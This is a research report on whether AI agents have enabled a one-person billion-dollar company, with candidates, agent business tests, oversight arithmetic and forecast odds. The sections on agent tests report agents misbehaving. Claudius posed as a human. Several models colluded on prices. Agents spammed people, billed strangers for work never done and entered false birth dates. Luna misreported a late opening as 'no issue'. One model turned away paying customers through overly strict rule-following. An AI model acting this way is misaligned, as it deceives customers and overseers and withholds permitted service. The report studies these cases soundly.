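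Broca told Garfinkle that he relies on a "virtual team", with a law firm as his general counsel and a company that runs servers for AI agents as his infrastructure staff. He thinks these firms care as much as employees would about Polsia's growth, because they earn more if it grows. The arrangement fits the middle reading but not the strict one, because the lawyers do work that an employee might otherwise do. The server company is closer to a standard supplier.

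Working alone has also become part of the company's appeal. Broca said that he was at first alone only "for now", but that people online were so impressed that it was turning into "an odd performance" to see how far he could go. He sells AI that runs businesses for other solo founders, so having no employees advertises his product and gives him a reason to use an outside firm where another founder might hire.

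Polsia's value is much less certain than its headcount. At 22 times revenue, the multiple investors paid for Lovable in August, $10 million a year in revenue would make Polsia worth $220 million. Broca has also raised $30 million. If his investors received between 10% and 20% of the company, which would be ordinary for a young startup, they valued it at $150 million to $300 million. To be worth $1 billion, Polsia would have to be valued at 100 times that revenue.

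These estimates make Broca a plausible match for the unnamed person whom Amodei described in May as "worth several hundred million". Anthropic would have known his company, because Broca was paying for Anthropic's models at some point before the summer. But the match is uncertain, because his revenue was smaller in May and the valuation here is a guess. Base44 had sold for too little to fit that description, and the personal-assistant startup Instinct was worth only $50 million that spring.

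Medvi remains the best guess for Amodei's two-person companies. He used the plural, but no second company that clearly fits has come to light.

### Instinct and Flapping Airplanes

Investors value some young AI companies at billions of dollars before they have any revenue. Raising money at such a valuation looks like the fastest way to create a one-person billion-dollar company, because a founder with a strong enough reputation could do it before hiring anyone.

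Instinct's valuation rose quickly in 2026. Its founder, Noah Shinn, is 23 and left the AI company Sierra in September 2025. Its assistant answers email, books travel and cancels subscriptions in response to text messages. Realtid's *Inget pris, inga intäkter* traces the company's valuation from $50 million in the spring of 2026 to $500 million in early August and $2.5 billion on 26 August. In September, Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue led a $1 billion investment at a $10 billion valuation, according to CzechCrunch's *Je mu 23, dělá pro něj jen 14 lidí*. The service was still free and open only to invited users.

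By then Instinct had 14 employees, a figure that also appears in Under30CEO's *AI Personal Assistant Startup Instinct Lands Billion-Dollar Round*. That is 1.4 people per billion dollars of value, about half of WhatsApp's ratio in 2014. But the forecast is about the number of people, not the ratio. Shinn is very unlikely to have been alone when Instinct passed $1 billion in August, because he would have had to hire all 14 employees in about a month, and he had been raising money since the spring.

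The first investors in Flapping Airplanes, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, put in $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Under30CEO's *Series A Funding Hits $1B*. In October 2026, nine months after its launch, the company raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion. It has a couple of dozen staff and no product for sale, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026). Investors are paying for the chance that its researchers can train large models on far less data.

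This company was never one person either. Aidan Smith and the brothers Asher and Ben Spector founded it together. A single founder probably wouldn't have done as well with the same plan, because this kind of research needs several specialists, and the investors' money is partly for hiring more of them.

A famous researcher could still register a company alone and raise money at a $1 billion valuation the same week. Until its first hire, the company would meet the wording of Krieger's question. But it would not support Amodei's argument, and it would fail under the middle reading, because AI would not yet have done any of the company's work. Many people would probably count it anyway, especially if it happened before the end of December.

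### Claims that name no company

In a 2026 article, the Founder Institute, which runs courses for people starting companies, announced that the first solo unicorn had arrived "earlier this year", when a product built largely by one person sold in a billion-dollar deal. The article did not name the founder or the buyer.

No known deal fits the claim. Base44 sold the year before, for less than a tenth of that amount. The date would fit OpenClaw, which Steinberger built alone, so the claim may be a garbled account of his move to OpenAI, though that move involved no deal for the product. A real purchase at that price would have drawn wide press coverage, and it is hard to see why an organization that wanted to inspire founders would leave out the name.

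Another Founder Institute article uses a much weaker definition. It says the first solo unicorns are emerging, but describes them as companies "aiming at a billion-dollar valuation", which any founder can do. Both articles end by inviting readers to apply to the institute's programs, so the institute benefits if readers believe the goal is within reach.

Horne uses "unicorn" in a similar way. He published his post *The one-person unicorn* in September, after leaving a startup he had co-founded and building the website, app and supporting software for his new company, Leave, in two days. He says the team is one person "for now". Leave was still collecting names for a waitlist, so "unicorn" describes his ambition.

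The Founder Institute's first article defines the company as a product built largely by one person and sold for a billion dollars. That definition is loose enough that it would also include companies from long before AI agents. Markus Persson started the computer game Minecraft by himself, and Microsoft bought his company, Mojang, for $2.5 billion in 2014, more than a decade before Amodei made his forecast. Mojang had about 40 employees by the time of the sale, according to Nolan.

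### Plenty of Fish did it alone without AI agents

The dating site Plenty of Fish met the headcount test in 2008, when Markus Frind ran it alone, without AI agents, and made $10 million in profit. Broca, the best-known solo founder with agents, expects about $10 million in revenue in 2026, before paying for computing and other expenses, so by this measure his business is less profitable than Frind's was.

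Members of a dating site like Plenty of Fish write the profiles and send the messages, so they produce most of what other members come for. Few businesses have this advantage. AI agents may let founders work alone in many other fields, such as running software for small firms, though none of these founders has yet earned as much as Frind.

Frind's company was still well short of a billion dollars. It would have been worth $200 million at 20 times profit, and $1 billion only at 100 times profit. Even when Frind later sold it, after hiring a team, it brought in little more than half a billion dollars.

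The example also makes Amodei's update from May 2026 less impressive, because a one-person business worth several hundred million dollars is not much beyond what Frind may already have had in 2008. A one-person company worth $1 billion would be a clear step up, but a judge would still need to ask how much AI contributed. It might have contributed little if the company were another dating site that spread by word of mouth.

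### The candidates against the criteria

Medvi fails the middle reading on two counts, because the founder's brother works there and nobody has set a valuation for the company. Its use of outside firms would also rule it out under the strict reading.

| Candidate | People | Outside help | Value, and who set it | What AI did | Reading met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi, spring 2026 | 2 | Extensive, including doctors and pharmacies | No valuation; sales of about $1.1 billion a year at the spring pace | Code, ads and some customer service | Loose |
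| Base44, June 2025 | 7 | Lawyers for the sale | About $80 million at first, paid by Wix | Most of the code, testing and some marketing | None |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | 1 main developer | Sponsorship from OpenAI | No sale and no known price | The product is an AI agent | None |
| Polsia, summer 2026 | 1 | Law firm and infrastructure company | Perhaps $150 million to $300 million, estimated from its funding | Customer service and much of the other work | None |
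| Instinct, September 2026 | At least 14 | Not known | $10 billion, set by investors | The product is an AI agent | None |
| Flapping Airplanes, early 2026 | At least 3 | Not known | $1.5 billion, set by investors | The company does AI research | None |
| Plenty of Fish, 2008 | 1 | Not known | No valuation; perhaps $200 million at 20 times profit | No AI agents | None |

No known company meets the strict or the middle reading. Medvi meets the loose one if a sales pace measured in the spring is enough. Exame similarly reported in October that industry analysts consider the forecast right in direction but not yet literally true.

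Each half of the forecast has come true, but in different companies. Polsia has one person, and investors have valued Instinct at ten times the required amount. If the estimate in the table is right, Polsia would need to become roughly three to seven times as valuable, without hiring anyone, to meet the forecast. Instinct's valuation rose twentyfold between early August and September, but Instinct had a team, and its investors thought its product could reach almost everyone.

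## Whether AI agents can run a business with little supervision

To grow several times larger without hiring anyone, Polsia would need its agents to do most of the extra work without asking its founder, Ben Broca. Several groups have tested how much agents can do alone by giving them shops, bank accounts and simulated companies to run. The agents have improved quickly since 2025, but in the newest test, from December 2026, all 15 businesses lost money.

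### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler.

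Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. It once claimed to be a human who would deliver orders in person.

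Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would fix many of these errors, and the second phase largely proved it right. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes this phase, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could see what each item had cost, and it had a customer database and a web browser. Requiring it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

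Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. A founder who relies on one agent to check another could have the same problem.

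Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The United States has banned onion futures since 1958, and the deal fell through only because another employee mentioned the ban. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

The agents did worse with customers outside Anthropic. In a trial at the Wall Street Journal's office, they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Even in the improved shop at Anthropic's office, Claudius had to check with a human before it bought anything.

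These results are now a year or more old. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. By the end of 2025, the best models were running the vending machine profitably, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*.

### Vending-Bench and a simulated software company

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which every model manages the same business for a year. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages one vending machine for a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute different goods, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds.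 An agent that fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. For the others, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

Every model failed the first version of the simulation in late 2024, and the best of them emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, which had beaten its main rivals early in the year, scored about $8,000. The best score therefore nearly doubled in well under a year. The leading models now work steadily through the whole simulation, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The business is still very small, since a machine that earned $15,000 a year would be worth $300,000 at 20 times profit.

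In another version, several agents run competing vending machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 started to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, so an agent that made such a deal for a real company could expose that company to prosecution.

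CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University, simulates a company closer to the kind Amodei predicted. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* explains that the agent runs a subscription software business for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It decides on prices, advertising, research, server capacity and customer support, and it negotiates with corporate buyers. It has to infer customer satisfaction from complaints and cancellations. It pays costs immediately, but the resulting revenue may take weeks to arrive.

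In the June 2026 results, most models went bankrupt and only three finished with more money than they started with. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all of them. If fixed rules were enough to survive, the market wasn't impossible, and most of the models probably failed because they didn't stick to a sensible plan. Stronger models have come out since.

### Real businesses in 2026

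In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the goods, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two of them. A founder who let an agent hire people might no longer have a one-person company. Humans signed the lease and helped with permits, and Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

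After five months, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so a human manager could easily have lost as much. The founders of Andon Labs had not expected the shop to make much money. But people did more of the managing than the word "autonomous" suggests. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and described Luna as an AI with a checklist. Luna mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking for it to be removed.

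Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before anyone acted. Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to look for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, so a solo founder would have had to notice the problem first. Luna recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

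The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, arranged permits and an electricity contract and hired two baristas. But it also ordered 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu needed, according to Pavel Dukach's *Как ИИ управляет реальным бизнесом*, an opinion column on the Ukrainian site Focus. The café took in about $4,800 in its first two weeks. Both the café and the San Francisco shop lost money at first because of rent and wages, although the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests the café was a success.

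A test with fewer restrictions went worse. In September 2026, the research group Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything, and most were idle for most of the time, according to the group's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers canceled the invoices, but a founder who was not watching the agent might not have found out in time to do so.

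Andon Labs published the newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 5 December 2026. Three current models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and the ability to create subagents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. Many of the products were services a freelancer might sell, such as a translation or an energy report that a builder needs for a permit, so the test also shows how well agents do small paid jobs.

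| Model | Sales across five businesses | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It sent 21 requests for human help and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Gemini 4 Neon worked more independently, but it promised customers things it didn't have and entered false birth dates on two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date.

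Claude Fable 5.2 is the most informative case, because it found customers. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 to bring in $698, an average of $156 for each $63 sale. All the sales came through Google ads, and 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even. That supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close, although the figures leave out the cost of running the AI. The trial also lasted only three days, and many businesses run by people would have lost money in that time too.

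In one respect, these tests are harder than Amodei's forecast requires, because they have no founder to choose the product, correct the agents and stop a bad plan. The results are therefore better evidence of how much work the founder would still have to do.

### How much offices let agents do alone

Businesses still seem to supervise most of their AI. Economists at the finance company Ramp compared its customers' AI use on each day of the week with their ordinary card spending, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Sunday's share of weekly AI use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Agents that worked on their own should keep running through the weekend, so the economists concluded that employees start and supervise most AI use during working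 hours.

That conclusion is plausible, but the data can't show whether it is correct. Even an agent that answers business customers without supervision would have little to do on a Sunday, because the customers aren't at work. A few solo founders whose agents run all weekend would barely change the totals.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. A solo founder is unlikely to be an expert in all of software, tax, advertising and law, and will probably have to give more instructions in the fields they know less well.

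### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

Amdahl's law, which Amodei brought up in May 2026, helps explain why people still have so much to do when agents work faster. If coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour job and becomes ten times faster, the job still takes 64 hours (4 for coding and 60 for everything else), which is about 1.6 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would go only about 1.7 times faster.

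Amodei named verification, security, code review and design among the new limits, according to traeai. Anthropic's teams were releasing products two to five times as fast as before and also building up technical debt, the shortcuts and flaws in a program that someone has to fix later. He suggested that AI might help clear that debt or at least track it.

Speeding up the checking would help a founder much more than speeding up the coding further. If checking takes another 40 of the 100 hours and also becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Anthropic has begun to speed up its own checking with an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change to its code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. But a founder saves this time only if they trust the reviewer enough not to repeat its work.

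### Errors that nobody is there to catch

Agents can stray from their tasks when nobody is monitoring them. During the second phase of Project Vend, staff at Anthropic sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and its chief executive had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped these chats, but only after people had read the messages.

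An agent's own records can also hide a mistake. In July 2026, a worker at Andon Market told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", according to News Anyway. A founder who read only the log would not have known that anything was wrong.

Ordinary oversights can do far more damage than that. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 reported accidents involving AI agents and ran five current models through them, according to HeadTopics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト*. The models repeated up to about 30 percent of the accidents. Sixty-two of the 108 accidents involved no attacker; the agents had overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test system that shared a database with the live one or a payment in the wrong unit. A program checked the final state of the files and data, so the results didn't depend on the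 agents' own reports.

The researchers traced 72 harmful cases to their causes. The agent acted on the wrong target in 23 cases and took a serious step without a check or a limit in 21. Most of the harm still occurred when the instructions repeated a rule such as "don't change this". A founder would probably do better with limits that the agent can't override, such as a cap on the bank card or an account that can read the customer database but not delete it.

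### Who answers in law

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. The company that uses the agent is generally responsible for what the agent does, including the contracts it makes and what it tells customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The FDA likewise sent Medvi its warning letter about misleading marketing, although Medvi's founder blamed an outside agency.

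A founder who has set up a limited company usually doesn't have to pay its debts personally, but remains liable for their own fraud and often for their own negligence. In a large company, a court might have to work out which of several managers should have stopped a harmful agent, whereas a one-person company has only the founder. A founder who left an agent running after learning that it had sent false invoices would have a weak defense if it sent more.

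The founder could try to recover the money from the AI's developer, but developers' terms commonly limit such claims. Insurance may cover part of the loss. Employment law also applies if an agent hires people. The workers at Andon Market are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so the company is responsible for Luna's mistakes as a manager.

### Checking only the decisions that matter

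A solo founder doesn't have to check everything the agents do, just as managers of large companies don't read every email their staff send. Agents could handle routine work alone and ask the founder about the few decisions that could do real damage. Whether one person can keep up then depends on how many actions the agents take, how often they are wrong and how well the founder chooses what to check.

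In Vending-Bench, running a single vending machine takes 8 to 16 messages a day. The company with 167,000 customers described earlier, which would be worth $1 billion at ten times revenue, would get about 280 support requests a day. If each request takes five actions, such as looking up the account and issuing a refund, support alone would take 1,400 actions a day. Coding, advertising, sales and bookkeeping might bring the total to 2,000. A founder who spends three minutes checking each action could check 100 of them in five hours.

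The table compares a founder who picks those 100 actions at random with one who picks well enough to catch three quarters of all errors. It assumes that one missed error in 1,000 is serious, such as a leak of customer data or an illegal contract. (All these rates are illustrative.)

| Share of actions that are wrong | Errors a day | Missed a day, random checks | Missed a day, well-chosen checks | Serious errors a year, random checks | Serious errors a year, well-chosen checks |
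|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 100 | 95 | 25 | 35 | 9 |
| 1 percent | 20 | 19 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 percent | 2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If agents get 1 action in 1,000 wrong and the founder chooses well which actions to check, a serious error goes uncaught about once every five years, which many companies could tolerate. At 1 in 100 it happens about twice a year, and at 1 in 20 nearly every month. So selective checking can work, but only with agents that are already very reliable. Nobody has published an error rate for all the work in a one-person company, and the rate would differ a lot between tasks.

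The count also treats errors as independent, but they often aren't. If an agent misreads the refund policy, it may make the same mistake with every customer who asks. A founder who spots one case can correct the rest, but the mistake could affect thousands of customers before anyone notices.

Choosing what to check is hard. If the agents decide which cases to pass on, the founder depends on the same judgment that failed in Project Vend. Fixed rules avoid this, for instance by sending the founder every contract and every payment above $1,000. But the onion deal was worth about $260, so the payment rule would have missed it. The contract rule would have sent it to the founder, who would still have needed to know about a 1958 law on onions. No sensible rule would have sent the founder a birth date on a sign-up form.

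Broca's company is the best evidence that selective checking works in practice. His agents were serving 10,000 customers in July 2026, but he hasn't published an error rate, so it isn't clear how many errors he misses. If the agents' actions increase in proportion to customers, their error rate would have to fall by 90% at 100,000 customers to keep the daily number of errors the same.

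## How often one-person businesses grow large, and what odds forecasters gave

Very few businesses without employees take in as much as the $10 million that Broca expects from Polsia in 2026. The United States had 29.8 million businesses with no paid employees in 2022, according to the Census Bureau (2025). Together they took in $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each. Only 963, or about one in 31,000, took in more than $5 million.

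More than half of those 963 were in finance and insurance, and a third were in arts, entertainment and recreation. Professional, scientific and technical services, which includes consultants and custom software programmers, had 5 out of about 4 million. The information sector, which includes software publishers, had none on record. So before AI agents existed, large businesses without staff were most common in finance, the sector that includes proprietary trading, which Frey listed as one of the fields Amodei considered most likely.

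These counts don't match the forecast exactly. They exclude a company whose founder incorporates and draws a salary, because the founder is then legally an employee, even though such a company has the one human employee Krieger asked about. They also include businesses run by two partners with nobody on the payroll.

Until 2022, Census Bureau counts of businesses without employees left out many of the largest ones. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) explain in *The age of the solopreneur*, an essay from the payments company Stripe, that the bureau assumed any business above a certain revenue had employees and counted it as an employer even if the owner reported working alone. When the bureau raised the revenue limits in 2022, the number of large businesses without employees jumped. Part of that increase came from the rule change, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Some businesses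 above the new limits may still be missing, which could be why none appear in software publishing.

The Census count also includes businesses that hire contractors. The payroll company Gusto estimates in *Not So Solo* that American businesses without employees pay contractors about $72 billion a year. That averages about $2,400 per business, but roughly a quarter of these owners spend more than 25 percent of their revenue on contractors. A business that passes $5 million without employees may therefore still have a lot of human help.

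### More founders are starting alone

The total grew only 2 percent in 2023, to 30.4 million, according to the Census Bureau (2026). Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that new applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those from companies likely to hire have stayed roughly flat. Nearly half the growth came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology and finance.

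An application comes before the business exists, when nobody knows whether the applicant will hire. The Census Bureau predicts this with a statistical model whose inputs include the industry and whether the applicant plans to pay wages. A founder whose application is rated unlikely to lead to hiring within two years could still build a team later.

Tedeschi and colleagues consider whether fraud explains the surge. In 2020, a federal loan program gave people a reason to register businesses they never meant to run, but no comparable program exists now. Registrations have also risen abroad, by roughly 40 percent in Australia and 80 percent in France since 2017. Among businesses that joined Stripe in 2025, the share that reached $1 million in total revenue within a year was about 30 percent higher than among those that joined in 2023. But Stripe can't tell which of these businesses have employees,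 so its figures are better evidence that the new businesses are real than that one person runs each of them.

Estimates of how many startups have a solo founder vary widely.

| Source | Companies counted | Share with a solo founder |
|---|---|---|
| Carey | Corporations formed through Stripe Atlas, second quarter of 2026 | 63 percent |
| Carta | New US startups on Carta, first half of 2025 | 36.3 percent |
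| Calcalist | New startups in a report by altshare, second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 25 percent |

The first figure comes from *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026), an analysis of Stripe Atlas, Stripe's paid service for setting up a company. *Atlas Year* (Collison, 2025) says that more than 20 percent of new Delaware C corporations, the type of company that venture investors usually require, are now set up through Atlas. Carta and altshare help startups manage their equity. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) puts the share of startups with solo founders at 23.7 percent in 2019, and Calcalist reports that altshare's figure almost doubled in four years. It is therefore much clearer that the share has risen than how large it is.

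The newsletter Solo Founders attributes the gap between Stripe's and Carta's figures to timing. Stripe counts companies when they incorporate, while Carta tends to count them once they start raising money. Many solo founders may give up, find a partner or decide against outside investors before they appear in Carta's data.

All three sources count founders, not workers. Solo Founders describes Poetic, an AI company with one founder that reached at least $10 million in yearly revenue within a year and had four people by then.

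### The gap between the top and the middle

Carey reports that the median solo startup formed through Atlas in 2025 had 23 percent less revenue in its first six months than the median one a year earlier. The revenue level that only a tenth of these startups exceed rose 19 percent and is now 61 times the median, up from 34 times four years ago. This fits the argument that AI makes products easier to build but customers harder to win, although an influx of casual founders would also pull the median down.

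A widening gap favors the forecast, which needs only one extraordinary company. But Carey compared solo startups whose products depend on AI models with other solo startups, and found that the AI startups had almost twice the revenue overall after two years, with most of the difference between the median and the 95th percentile. At the 99th percentile, the two groups earned nearly the same. AI products therefore seem to have helped many good companies earn more, but not the companies at the very top.

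That comparison covers companies founded in 2022 and 2023, before today's AI agents existed. It also groups companies by what they sell, though a founder selling an ordinary product could have used AI for all the work behind it. The comparison is modest evidence against the forecast, and data on companies founded in 2025 could differ considerably.

Carey found that nearly 30 percent of first-month customers returned the next month at the top tenth of solo startups, compared with 8 percent at typical ones. Many of these customers may have made a single purchase, but the 5 percent monthly loss in the earlier example of a company with 167,000 subscribers still seems optimistic. The top startups were also more likely to charge by subscription and to sell to businesses.

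Companies with several founders start slower than those with one, but later overtake them. By the end of the second year, top-decile teams had 53 percent more revenue than top-decile solo founders, even after Carey accounted for investors' money. Among the top 1 percent of companies without outside funding, the difference was only 5 percent. A very good solo founder can apparently keep up with a very good team for two years, though some of these founders had employees by then.

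Solo founders make their first hire a median of 399 days after incorporation, compared with 480 days for companies with several founders, according to Mean CEO, a blog that relays Carta's figures. A co-founder can do work that a solo founder has to hire someone to do. Most of these companies predate current AI agents, so later data may show a longer wait before the first hire.

Solo founders also find it harder to get a valuation from investors. According to Carta, they led 30 percent of the startups founded in 2024 but received 14.7 percent of the cash raised that year in priced rounds, in which investors agree on a price per share. Much of that cash went to companies founded earlier, when solo founders were rarer, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Mean CEO cites a fairer comparison from another Carta report, in which solo founders started 35 percent of the companies incorporated in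 2024 but only 17 percent of those that raised venture capital before the year ended. A solo-founded company was less than half as likely as one founded by a team to raise money that quickly.

The best-known solo businesses are still small compared with the $1 billion in Amodei's forecast. Pieter Levels, a Dutch developer, single-handedly runs a group of products with $3 million in annual recurring revenue, according to SUCCESS. At ten times revenue, they would be worth $30 million. Danny Postma's HeadshotPro makes $3.6 million a year, but SUCCESS calls it only "near-solo".

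### How many would pass $100 million

Bhave estimated that a one-person billion-dollar company would need $100 million in yearly revenue, the same figure as the earlier calculation at ten times revenue. No one-person company came close when he wrote in 2024. The Census figures allow a rough estimate of how many businesses without employees should be that large.

The estimate depends on how quickly businesses become rarer as revenue rises. According to the Census Bureau, the 29.8 million businesses had average revenue of $57,000, and 963 of them took in more than $5 million. If we assume that a quarter of all the businesses, about 7.5 million, took in more than the average, then about 7,700 times as many businesses were above $57,000 as above $5 million. The second level is 88 times the first, and 7,700 is about 88 squared. At that rate, multiplying the revenue level by ten leaves one hundredth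 as many businesses above it.

If the same pattern continues, there should be one 400th as many businesses with revenue above $100 million as above $5 million, because the revenue threshold is 20 times higher and 20 squared is 400.

| Sector | Above $5 million in 2022 | Projected above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 542 | 1.4 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 322 | 0.8 |
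| Transportation and warehousing | 40 | 0.1 |
| Wholesale trade | 29 | 0.07 |
| Retail trade | 25 | 0.06 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 5 | 0.01 |
| All six | 963 | 2.4 |

The assumed quarter makes little difference. With a tenth the total would be about 4.4, and with half it would be about 1.5.

The projection suggests that two or three American businesses without employees might already have had $100 million in revenue in 2022, but nearly all of them would be in finance or the arts. A singer who takes in $100 million during a world tour can't sell the business for $1 billion, because the buyer would not get the singer. A trading business has a similar problem. Among professional and technical businesses, the projection gives about a one in 80 chance that at least one had $100 million in revenue. If AI has tripled the number with revenue above $5 million since 2022,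 the chance rises to about one in 27.

The weakest assumption is that the pattern continues past $5 million. The numbers may fall faster above that level, because growing businesses reach a point where the owner has to hire. AI agents could delay that point, in which case the numbers would fall more slowly than in 2022. The count for professional services is also so small that a few more businesses would change the result substantially.

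The projection is a reason to expect few one-person billion-dollar companies, but it can't rule one out, and one would be enough for Amodei's forecast to come true. Even a good projection describes only what usually happens. A product that spreads from user to user, as Plenty of Fish did, can grow far beyond anything its owner's peers have built. Investors could also value a company at $1 billion before it has any revenue, as they did with Instinct, and such a company wouldn't appear on this curve.

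### What the forecasting sites said

Amodei reportedly put the chance of a one-person billion-dollar company by the end of 2026 at 70 to 80 percent. Forecasters on public sites thought it much less likely. Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025), which opened in July 2025, two months after Amodei gave his answer, asks whether it will happen before 2030. By that November, 60 forecasters together put the chance at 6 percent. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, it comes to less than 2 percent by the end of 2026.

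Those odds are more than a year old and predate Polsia's launch. Forecasters would probably have given higher odds after news of a solo founder raising money at a high valuation.

On Manifold, people bet play money on which company will be first. *What will be the first one-person company* disqualifies a company that uses contractors as a substitute for employees but allows contractors "in the typical sense". The person who wrote the question decides whether a company's use of contractors is allowed. The $1 billion valuation can come from a funding round, a private share market or the stock market. Under these rules, Medvi would be ineligible, and Polsia would probably be eligible because it uses an outside law firm much as other startups do.

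In June 2026, when only two people had traded, the option "Other" stood at 75 percent there. This means only that the eventual winner is probably not one of the companies already listed, and it doesn't measure the chance that a winner will appear at all.

A user commenting on the same question cites a report that Polsia raised its $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, which falls within the earlier estimate of $150 million to $300 million. At that valuation, Polsia would have to quadruple in value to meet the forecast. The figure also makes Broca a somewhat better match for the founder Amodei described in May, although $250 million is at the low end of "several hundred million".

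Manifold's prediction market *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* stood at 37 percent in April 2025, a month before Amodei's forecast. Its rules are much stricter than his forecast. The company must trade on the New York Stock Exchange, must never have hired anyone full-time besides the founder and must not outsource any core activity. A private company could meet Amodei's forecast years before any company met these rules. The 37 percent is weak evidence because the market had few traders, and people have little reason to correct a price that won't be settled until 2040.

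Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money, don't appear to have listed the question.

### Amodei's forecast about code

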